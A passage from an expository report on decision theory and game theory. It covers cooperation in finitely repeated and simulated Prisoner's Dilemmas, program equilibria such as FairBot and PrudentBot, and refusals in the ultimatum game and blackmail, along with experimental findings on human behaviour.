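Even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary rational player, he still has a reason to imitate Tit for Tat as long as he isn't sure that she knows, and she has a reason to play along. Doubt about payoffs has a weaker effect. If each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, then cooperation until near the end is one equilibrium, but there are others without it. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also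 enough to make cooperation possible.

So the loss of *N* points per player is a worst case for CDT, and it depends on a degree of mutual certainty that people rarely have. On the orthodox explanation, Row does well because Column can't be sure that Row is a CDT agent. This has the odd consequence that the two would fall back to 2 points per round if they came to know each other's reasoning perfectly and knew that they did. Two copies of a TDT program benefit from the same knowledge, since each cooperates because it knows the other runs the same program.

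### What people do when they know the end

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had New York University students play 20 or 30 games each, with a new random partner for each game. Some students played four-round games and others eight-round games, and all of them knew the number of rounds. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 51, and mutual defection 39. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

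Embrey and colleagues also calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to her partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be worth playing herself. With this report's payoffs, that minimum is 2/(*N* − 1), or 67% over four rounds and 29% over eight. The table gives the minimum for each version of the experiment, along with the students' cooperation rates from the sixteenth game onwards.

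| Game | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 33.2% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 55.2% |

The experimenters chose the payoffs so that cooperating would require the same belief about the other player in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. This counts against the popular idea that people cooperate in longer games because they can't think through so many steps of backward induction. A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while the loss from trusting a defector once stays the same.

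With practice, most students settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on. The share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved earlier, as backward induction predicts, but only by about one round for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to the students' choices and ran it for 1,000 games. Cooperation was still falling, but first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could stay above 80% even after long experience. In the other three games, the model's overall cooperation rate soon fell below 10%.

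Tests of the reputation theory have given mixed results. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which subjects cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of facing a computer playing Tit for Tat than when the chance was 0.1%, as Kreps and colleagues would predict. Cox and colleagues showed some players how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have weakened the effect of reputation by reducing players' uncertainty about their partners, but cooperation increased.

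The last round is the most informative for decision theory, because reputation no longer matters there. A player who cooperates in it must either care about the other player, have made a mistake, or believe that their choices are linked. Only 3–4% of the experienced students cooperated in it, which suggests that hardly any of them reasoned as Hofstadter hoped his friends would. In other experiments, the figure typically settles between 10% and 20%, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). That paper covers 7,668 ten-round games involving language models, and some of the models kept cooperating in most of their final rounds. Their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which looks more like a difference in values than in decision theory. They may also not have applied backward induction.

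### A one-shot game that works like a repeated one

Kovarik and colleagues show that CDT agents can cooperate even in a game they play only once, if both players are programs that a machine can simulate.

If the machine shows two programs a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they choose, they still defect. A program that has watched a simulation knows it is the real one, so nobody will react to its choice.

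Now let the simulated programs watch a simulation too, and so on down. At each level, the machine has a small probability, say 1%, of not running another simulation, in which case the pair at that level must choose without seeing one. The pair above sees their choices and then makes its own, and so on up to the real pair. Only the real pair's choices produce payoffs, and every program cares only about those payoffs. No program can tell whether it is real or simulated.

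Let *p* be the probability that the machine runs a further simulation, and let both programs follow grim trigger. Consider a program that has seen only cooperation in the levels below. With probability 1 − *p* it is real, and defecting gains it 2. With probability *p* it is in a simulation, and if it defects, the pair above will see the defection, every later pair will defect, and the real payoff will be 2 instead of 3. So it should cooperate if *p* is at least 2(1 − *p*), or equivalently if *p* is at least 2/3. At *p* = 99%, defecting has an expected gain of 0.02 and an expected loss of 0.99.

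The threshold is the same as in the repeated game because any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games. The deepest simulated pair chooses first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real pair corresponds to the last. The probability that exactly *k* simulations come before the real choice is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*). This is also the weight that a discounted repeated game gives to round *k* + 1 when the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

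The folk theorem therefore carries over, and the equilibria it allows still include extortion and constant defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect these equilibria to matter less in practice, since players would agree to use the machine only if each expected to gain. Backward induction also carries over. If the machine can run at most three simulations, a pair that has seen three knows it is real and defects. A pair that has seen two can infer that its choice won't affect the pair simulating it, so it defects too, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation for every other pair.

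Cooperation through simulation is easy to confuse with superrationality, because in both cases a program cooperates in a one-shot game with a player that can foresee its choice. But in a simulation, the real players see the simulated program's choice, which causes them to act differently. A CDT agent can accept this without changing its view of Newcomb's problem. Superrational players never observe each other's choices, so their cooperation depends on the disputed claim that a non-causal link is a reason to act. Whether the theories disagree therefore depends less on whether the game is repeated than on whether a player can observe the other's choice, real or simulated, before it finishes choosing.

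### Where CDT agents still fall behind

Linked agents can still do better than CDT agents when everyone knows which round is the last. How much better depends on how many rounds before the last the CDT agents start defecting. In each round of mutual defection, a CDT agent gets 1 point less than it would from mutual cooperation. Under common knowledge of rationality, CDT agents defect in all *N* rounds and lose *N* points each. In a long game between players with some doubt about each other, they lose perhaps only a few.

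Hidden moves can make cooperation harder for CDT agents, because grim trigger works only if players find out about defections. Suppose a defection is discovered with probability *d* and otherwise stays hidden for good. Defecting still gains 2 immediately, but the later loss of 1 per round occurs only with probability *d*, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 2/(2 + *d*). If one defection in ten is discovered, δ must be above 0.95, which means an average game of at least 21 rounds. If none are, CDT agents defect however long the game lasts. Copies of a TDT program still cooperate, because their cooperation doesn't depend on seeing each other's moves.

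The logical theories may also help players choose among the equilibria of the folk theorem. Two CDT agents can keep defecting for as long as each expects the other to defect, whereas copies of an agent that uses a logical theory can, in symmetric positions, choose the shared policy that gives each of them 3 points per round. Similarity helps much less when the players' positions differ, as in a four-round bargain that gives one player 14 points and the other 9.

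## Programs that read each other before playing

Two copies of a program can cooperate because each runs the same code as the other. Game theorists also have a model, called a program game, in which each program receives the other's exact code but need not be a copy of it. Two people each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program takes the other's full text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If the programs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the payoffs depend on the two acts *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁). A program can also refer to its own text, since programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself. The rules must also cover programs that never finish, for example by counting them as defectors.

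A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which the programs are the strategies.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) all described the same program, which compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

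If both people submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. Anyone who submits a different program faces defection, so she gets 2 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither person gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither responds to what it reads.

The same comparison of texts can enforce unequal bargains. Suppose the agreed text makes Column always cooperate and Row cooperate 70% of the time, and makes either program defect if the other's text differs. Row then expects 3.6 and Column 2.1. Column has no reason to submit anything else, since she would get at most 2. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, much like the one for repeated games. In this game, it implies that any pair of payoffs the players could produce by randomising independently can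 arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least 2.

CliqueBot's weakness is that a single extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has worked on many of the later programs, gives this example in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview. Both programs also defect if one of them states the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". People who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but programmers working separately are unlikely to write identical code. Looser comparisons are easy to fool. In an early tournament on LessWrong, many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

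### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither finishes.

FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev devised and Barasz and colleagues published, instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can encode statements about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

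It is harder to see what two FairBots do. They might both cooperate, each having found a proof about the other, or both defect, neither having found one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question:

*If Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

The "if" part doesn't hold for every statement. Although proofs are supposed to establish truths, Peano arithmetic can't prove in general that its own proofs do. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a particular statement only when it can prove the statement itself.

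Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. By its definition, FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A. So Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of A, then B". In the same way, it can prove "if there is a proof of B, then A".
2. Any proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Combining these, Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of 'A and B', then A and B are true".
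4. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

The argument never assumes that the two texts match. FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A reversed FairBot would defect if it found a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. By the same argument, two reversed FairBots would defect against each other.

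*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the previously open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its reverse, for a specific proof system. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while the reversed program looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either proof into the other without changing its length, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the reversed program would defect even though FairBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 5 while the reversed program cooperates and gets 0.

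No real program can check every possible proof. But Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots that check proofs only up to a length limit still cooperate with each other as long as their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3. It would have gotten 5 by defecting, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway.

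Barasz and colleagues count FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a waste and reject the idea that FairBot owes CooperateBot anything. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and made her sicker but didn't, so with suitable payoffs it counts as a cooperator. Yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to return the favor. The example works because nobody cares about the virus's interests and the virus can't predict what its host will do. If the player did care about CooperateBot, the payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

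An alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. A test involving a third program is necessary because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with them. Such a program can't tell them apart just by checking how they treat it.

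For the second test, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic would contain such a proof if it were inconsistent, and it can't prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot with a limit on proof length would need a higher limit for this test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general how much longer a proof must be to show that a search fails.

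The table gives the payoffs for each pairing, with the row program's first, and the row program's total against one opponent of each kind.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 11 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 13 |
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 6 |
| DefectBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 11 |

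FairBot's total score only ties DefectBot's here. FairBot scores 1 point more than DefectBot does against each of the two conditional cooperators, but 2 points less against CooperateBot because it cooperates. PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against every opponent in the table.

That isn't true against every opponent. Someone could write a program that cooperates with everything except PrudentBot, or one that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program that rules them out.

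Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. The eight included CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with limited proof length, but not PrudentBot. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In most populations, FairBot coexisted at the end with CooperateBot and a program modelled on Tit for Tat. None of the eight could do better against a population of FairBots than FairBot itself, whereas several could exploit a population of CooperateBots. The result depends somewhat on which programs take part, since 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation in a ten-program version.

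### Running the opponent's program

It may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, but running the network is easy. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

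When two of these programs meet, the real one usually simulates its opponent, which usually simulates the first program in turn, and so on. At each level, the chain stops with probability ε. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average, including the real one. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above copies it, and the cooperation passes up to the real program. The program works like Tit for Tat, with the innermost simulation taking the place of the first round.

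To see whether anyone could profit by submitting a different program, suppose that hers cooperates with probability *x*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and her expected payoff is

2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)*x*.

If ε is below 1/3, this is highest when *x* = 1, so she can't do better than always cooperate. Sustaining cooperation therefore requires the chain to continue at each level with probability at least 2/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger in the repeated game. A higher ε shortens the simulation but makes defection more tempting.

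Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. When ε is 5%, it averages 1.9 against DefectBot, which averages 2.15. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot rather than exploiting it.

Programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves this for FairBot and his own program. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that his program cooperates. His program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that his program cooperates would therefore guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with his program if PrudentBot's second test requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with high probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

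Simulation is harder with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts two new runs whenever it doesn't stop, so for a small ε the number of runs can grow without end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but if that opponent defects, the program can't tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves the problem by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation there will be, and each program can examine everyone's simulated choices at every earlier level. Simulation can then support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player to. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't reach some of the equilibria in Tennenholtz's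 theorem.

### Seeing only how alike the players are

Players can rarely read each other's full code. Machine-learning models would also struggle to use it, because at least one would have to take in a model as large as itself. One response is to have language models write short programs that can read each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied how language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma this way in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the approach to a foraging task.

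Another response is to reveal much less. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player sees only a number that measures how different the two players' policies are. Suppose each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number she sees is at or below it. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

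If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.8, the distance is 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.6 and the other player with probability 0.8. She gains 0.4 by defecting more often but loses 0.6 because the other player also defects more often. Her expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.8, so she has no reason to make the change.

This works only if the other player's cooperation is valuable enough. With the payoffs used in the table above, the same change would raise her expected payoff from 3 to 3.2, and cooperation would break down. A sharper measure of difference would restore cooperation. In the extreme case, a measure that shows only whether the policies are identical would let the players imitate CliqueBot.

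If the similarity measure can be chosen freely, the possible equilibria again include some with unequal payoffs. But in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the measure treats the players alike and meets a few other conditions, the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both the same payoff. Similarity can therefore help players select an equilibrium, a problem that reading the full code leaves unsolved. In experiments with a more complex game, however, randomly initialized neural networks learning by taking turns improving their responses to each other usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation if they had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies.

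Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more generally by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without affecting what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, observing a program on a set of test inputs won't support cooperation if the program can recognise the real game and defect only there. In their experiments, cooperation generally rose as the programs received better information about each other, with some exceptions when information was very poor.

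### What a CDT agent would submit

These results prove that conditional cooperation can be stable and safe from exploitation in a one-shot game, but not that the person who submits the program must follow a logical decision theory. The opponent's program reads hers, so her choice of program causally affects how it acts. If the opponent is FairBot, submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot raises her payoff from 2 to 3, and a CDT agent would take that gain into account. A CDT agent choosing among the four programs in the table could submit PrudentBot whichever program she expected to face. She doesn't need to resemble the other person or believe that their decisions are linked.

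The programs also don't follow any decision theory themselves. Filan observes that CliqueBot has its rule written into it and doesn't calculate expected utility. The same is true of FairBot and PrudentBot, neither of which refers to payoffs.

The theories do disagree when the agent is itself the program being read and must decide after reading its opponent. Barasz and colleagues compare this situation to Newcomb's problem. A CDT program facing FairBot treats FairBot's act as fixed, so it defects. FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects too, and each gets 2. An FDT program recognizes that FairBot's act depends on a proof about the FDT program's own output. If both programs can reason through that dependence, they cooperate and each gets 3. A causal theorist can reply that a CDT agent would have rewritten itself beforehand if given the chance.

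Barasz and colleagues say their theorems don't yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model assumes that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability and run computations that may be enormous. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually simple because it has one obvious outcome for FairBot to aim for. If players could cooperate in several ways and each preferred a different one, programs like FairBot would still have to bargain over which to choose.

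## Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is about the simplest case of bargaining over how to divide something. In this version, the proposer offers the responder a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $9 out of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. They play once and never meet again.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares the game to a used-car sale between the only seller and the only buyer in town. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who won't pay more than $5,300 leaves the seller a tenth of that value, just as a proposer who offers $1 leaves the responder a tenth of the $10.

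### Why CDT and EDT responders take $1

A CDT responder chooses after the offer is fixed. Accepting $1 makes her $1 richer than refusing, so she accepts, as she would any higher offer. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9.

An EDT responder accepts an offer of $1, even though she takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Before the offer arrives, learning that she will refuse low offers would be good news, because a proposer who can predict her would then offer more. But once she has seen the offer, refusing gives her no new evidence about it and leaves her with nothing. A proposer who knows that she follows EDT therefore offers $1.

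Either responder could do better by committing herself in advance. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a responder who promises a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts too little. In the $10 game, a binding contract to pay a friend $10 for accepting anything under $9 would be enough. Accepting $8 would then leave her $2 worse off than refusing, so a CDT responder would refuse it, and a proposer who knew about the contract would offer $9. Someone else has to enforce the commitment, because if she merely vowed to throw the money away after accepting a low offer, she would have no reason to keep the vow once she had the money.

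### A policy that raises the offer

A UDT responder can get $9 without a contract. Suppose that the proposer follows CDT and can simulate her reply to every possible offer. If her policy is to refuse anything below *t* dollars, his best offer is *t*, because a lower one would earn him nothing. She therefore gets *t*, and the highest *t* that still leaves him a gain is 9. Comparing complete policies, she finds that "refuse anything below $9" earns the most and adopts it. He offers $9 and keeps $1, for the same reason that a CDT responder accepts $1: it is better than nothing. (Two updateless players who each held out for $9 would both get nothing.)

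If the proposer predicts perfectly, a responder who would refuse $1 is never offered it, so she gives up nothing. In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, a UDT agent loses $100 half the time.

If the proposer can't predict her policy and offers $1, her refusal costs her $1 and him $9. Let *p* be the probability that he predicts her policy, and suppose that otherwise he always offers $1.

| Responder's policy | If he predicts it | If he offers $1 anyway | Expected | Better than accepting everything if |
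|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $1 | $1 | $1 | – |
| Refuse below $5 | $5 | $0 | $5*p* | *p* is above 20% |
| Refuse below $9 | $9 | $0 | $9*p* | *p* is above 11% |

So even a small chance of being predictable can justify holding out, because refusing a $1 offer loses only $1. Refusing costs more when proposers who can't predict the responder offer more. If they offer $4, the responder can get $4 every time by refusing only lower offers, so holding out for $9 is better only if *p* is above 4/9.

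Often a proposer knows only how responders in general behave. Suppose a share *u* of them refuse anything below *t*, and the rest accept everything. Offering $1 earns him 9(1 − *u*) on average, and offering *t* earns him 10 − *t* for certain. If the refusers hold out for $5, he will offer $5 once *u* is above 4/9. If they hold out for $9, *u* must be above 8/9 before he offers that much. A demand for $5 therefore works on a proposer who is much less sure that he faces a refuser than a demand for $9 would require.

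A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* asked whether anyone should still refuse a cent if the players were anonymous accounts that changed their names after every game. One reply was that if people accept a cent, they will be offered a cent. That is true of responders as a group, but it doesn't follow that any one of them should refuse. A single responder can hardly change *u*, so she just loses the cent by refusing unless many other responders' choices depend on the same reasoning as hers. Even then, the group's choice must determine whether *u* is above the proposer's threshold. Refusing under full anonymity therefore makes sense only if the players are linked in the same way as in superrational cooperation.

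Another commenter imagined a "5%-Bot", which offers 5% without thinking about the responder. A UDT responder accepts, since no policy would get her more. Yudkowsky gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The farmer should harvest it anyway, because no policy would change the yield.

### Where TDT and UDT part

A TDT responder also recognises that the proposer's forecast depends on her reasoning. But she updates on the offer before she decides, as she does on the coin in the counterfactual mugging, so she no longer counts her policy's effect on the offer. She compares $1 with nothing and accepts. A proposer who foresees this will offer $1. A UDT responder who is offered $1 still counts the games in which her policy brings an offer of $9.

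Arbital distinguishes TDT from UDT by which problems are a fair test of each. A problem is a fair test of TDT if the payoff depends only on what the agent does with the input it actually receives. For UDT, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do with other inputs. The ultimatum game is a problem of this second kind, since a responder who gets $9 does so because she would have refused $1, an offer she never sees. FDT agrees with UDT here if the agent chooses policies, but not if it updates first and then chooses an act.

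### Blackmail

Refusing to pay a blackmailer has the same structure. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an enemy who shares a terrible secret with the victim sets up a mechanism that will publish it unless she pays 10 bitcoins. Publication would badly hurt them both. A CDT victim pays, because the mechanism is already running and paying hurts her less than exposure would. An enemy who expects this has a reason to set the mechanism up. A UDT victim adopts a policy of refusing, because an enemy who can predict her refusal won't set up a mechanism that would hurt him and gain him nothing.

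Refusing blackmail requires much more reliable prediction than refusing the $1 offer. Suppose that publication would cost the victim the equivalent of 100 bitcoins. With probability *p*, the blackmailer predicts her policy and gives up if she would refuse. Otherwise, he makes the threat and carries it out if she doesn't pay. A policy of paying costs her 10 bitcoins either way, while a policy of refusing costs 100(1 − *p*) on average. Refusing is better only if *p* is above 90%, compared with 11% for holding out for $9 in the table above. The threshold is higher because defying a blackmailer who goes ahead costs 90 bitcoins more than paying him, while turning down $1 costs only that dollar.

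If the threatener is certain to go ahead whatever the victim's policy is, *p* is zero and UDT recommends paying. He is then like the 5%-Bot, but costs the victim more. It matters, though, why he doesn't respond to the victim's policy. If someone built an unstoppable mechanism because he expected victims to pay, the victim's policy affected whether the mechanism exists, and a policy of refusing might have prevented it. Yudkowsky makes this distinction between the field and a robot that refuses any share below $9. A proposer should be far less willing to give in to the robot if he believes somebody designed it, because giving in would reward people for building such robots.

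An agent that follows a logical decision theory (LDT) can also be the blackmailer. Arbital adds a third option, "nuke", to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves both players with −100. A CDT player moves first, and an LDT player sees the move. The LDT player's best policy is to defect if the CDT player cooperates and to nuke otherwise. The CDT player foresees this and cooperates, since 0 is better than −100. With the payoffs used so far, the LDT player gets 5.

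Now suppose the first player simulates the LDT player's choice of policy and nukes unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. The LDT player finds that every other policy leads to −100, and so cooperates unconditionally. The first player can then defect and take the 5 herself. Unlike the unstoppable mechanism, this threatener responds to her victim's policy, but she punishes refusal instead of giving up.

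UDT, at least as its formulas stand, resists blackmail only from threateners who give up when they foresee a refusal. It gives in to those who don't, which is a serious gap. Arbital suggests that the right theory would refuse them too, or refuse often enough that the threatener expects no gain, but describes deriving this result from general principles as an open problem.

### How people answer low offers

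Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates that fall steeply as offers get lower. They come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In its second study, 306 psychology students at California State University San Marcos each responded to 20 offers from a $10 pot, four at each level from $1 to $5. The experimenters told them that the offers came from 20 earlier participants and that a few randomly chosen students would be paid according to their decisions.

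| Offer | Accepted | Proposer's average earnings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

The students refused low offers often enough that a proposer who knew these rates and cared only about money would offer $5, an even split, though $4 earns almost as much. Offering $1, which is best against a CDT responder, earns the least.

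How often people refuse a low offer depends a lot on the setting. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 other students each saw a single offer of $2, and 54.3% accepted it, twice the rate in the table. At that rate, offering $2 would earn a proposer $4.34 on average. Students in the larger study may have refused $2 more often because they saw it next to offers of $5. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, an experiment with 27 participants, those who saw a fairer block of offers first refused 35% of offers overall, while those who saw an unfair block first refused 19%.

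More than 80% of the students in each of Calvillo and Burgeno's two studies were women, and none was over 43. Because only a few students were paid, the offers may have seemed hypothetical. Earlier work found that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) had the proposer choose between two divisions of 10. One always gave him 8 and the responder 2, while the other varied. How often responders refused the 2 depended systematically on the other division. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, report that only 9% refused when the other division gave the proposer all 10.

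Güney and Newell repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students in Sydney, who had to say in advance whether they would accept each possible division. A computer made the offers, but the students believed they came from other people. In a second experiment, the proposer did not choose the division. In a third, players dealt with each other repeatedly and could build reputations. The table shows how often responders refused the offer of 2.

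| Alternative division (proposer, responder) | Played once, proposer chooses | Played once, proposer doesn't choose | Repeated dealings, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| 2, 8 | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| 10, 0 | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| No alternative | 14% | 22% | 49% |

In the first experiment, responders were more than four times as likely to refuse the offer of 2 when the proposer could have split the money evenly as when he had no alternative. *The other side of the coin*, a study of the hormone oxytocin, found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 55% and 22% respectively.

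### Policy, fairness or habit

Yudkowsky takes these results as a sign that people behave rather like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. Refusing 2 makes sense as a policy if a proposer who foresees the refusal would offer 5 instead, but not if the proposer can't offer more. Yudkowsky admits that people, unlike his theoretical agents, don't know each other's algorithms. He suggests that they may have a good sense of whom they are likely to meet, or that evolution gave them an instinct for refusing.

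Falk and colleagues' result rules out the simple alternative that people just dislike unequal outcomes, because the division of 8 and 2 is equally unequal in all four games. But people may also dislike being treated unfairly on purpose. A proposer who passes over an even split has treated the responder unfairly, while one who had no choice hasn't. This explanation predicts much the same pattern, even if responders never think about influencing offers.

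Two of Güney and Newell's results fit a concern for fairness better than a policy of refusing low offers to get better ones. When the proposer had no control over the division, 37% of responders still refused the offer of 2 if an even split had been possible. No policy could have changed an offer that the proposer didn't choose, so a UDT responder who understood this would have accepted. In the original version, fewer people refused when the alternative would have given them 8 than when it would have given them 5. A responder who wants the most money has more to gain by refusing when the alternative is 8, because a proposer who foresaw the refusal would rather keep 2 than get nothing. A logical decision theorist can reply that people hold out only for a fair share. That would explain the lower rate, but the explanation would then depend largely on fairness.

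A third explanation is that people learn to refuse bad offers in everyday life, where they deal with the same people again and others hear how they behaved. Under those conditions, refusing can be rational even under CDT. In an anonymous laboratory game, people may just be following the habit. Güney and Newell reasoned that if so, refusals should increase when reputation is at stake. Refusals rose sharply when the proposer had no alternative, but didn't increase when he could have split the money evenly. Güney and Newell concluded that reputation mattered only when fairness concerns were weak. But the lack of an increase with the even split is not strong evidence against the habit explanation, because people who already treated a single game as part of a series would have had no reason to change.

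In a study by Calvillo and Burgeno, students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers accepted slightly more offers of every size. This counts against the view that refusals come from careful reasoning about policies. But test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in acceptance, and the researchers say the high scorers may simply have understood the game better. If refusing is an instinct that evolved because it brought better offers, it would feel like anger to the person refusing and look like an intuitive reaction in such a study.

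People who refuse low offers also don't seem to follow a logical decision theory elsewhere. Calvillo and Burgeno mention a study by Yamagishi and colleagues in which refusing unfair offers was unrelated to behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This makes it less likely that people use a single general way of deciding in both games. It doesn't refute the policy explanation, because cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma requires a link between the two players' choices, whereas a refusal can be worthwhile if the proposer merely expects it.

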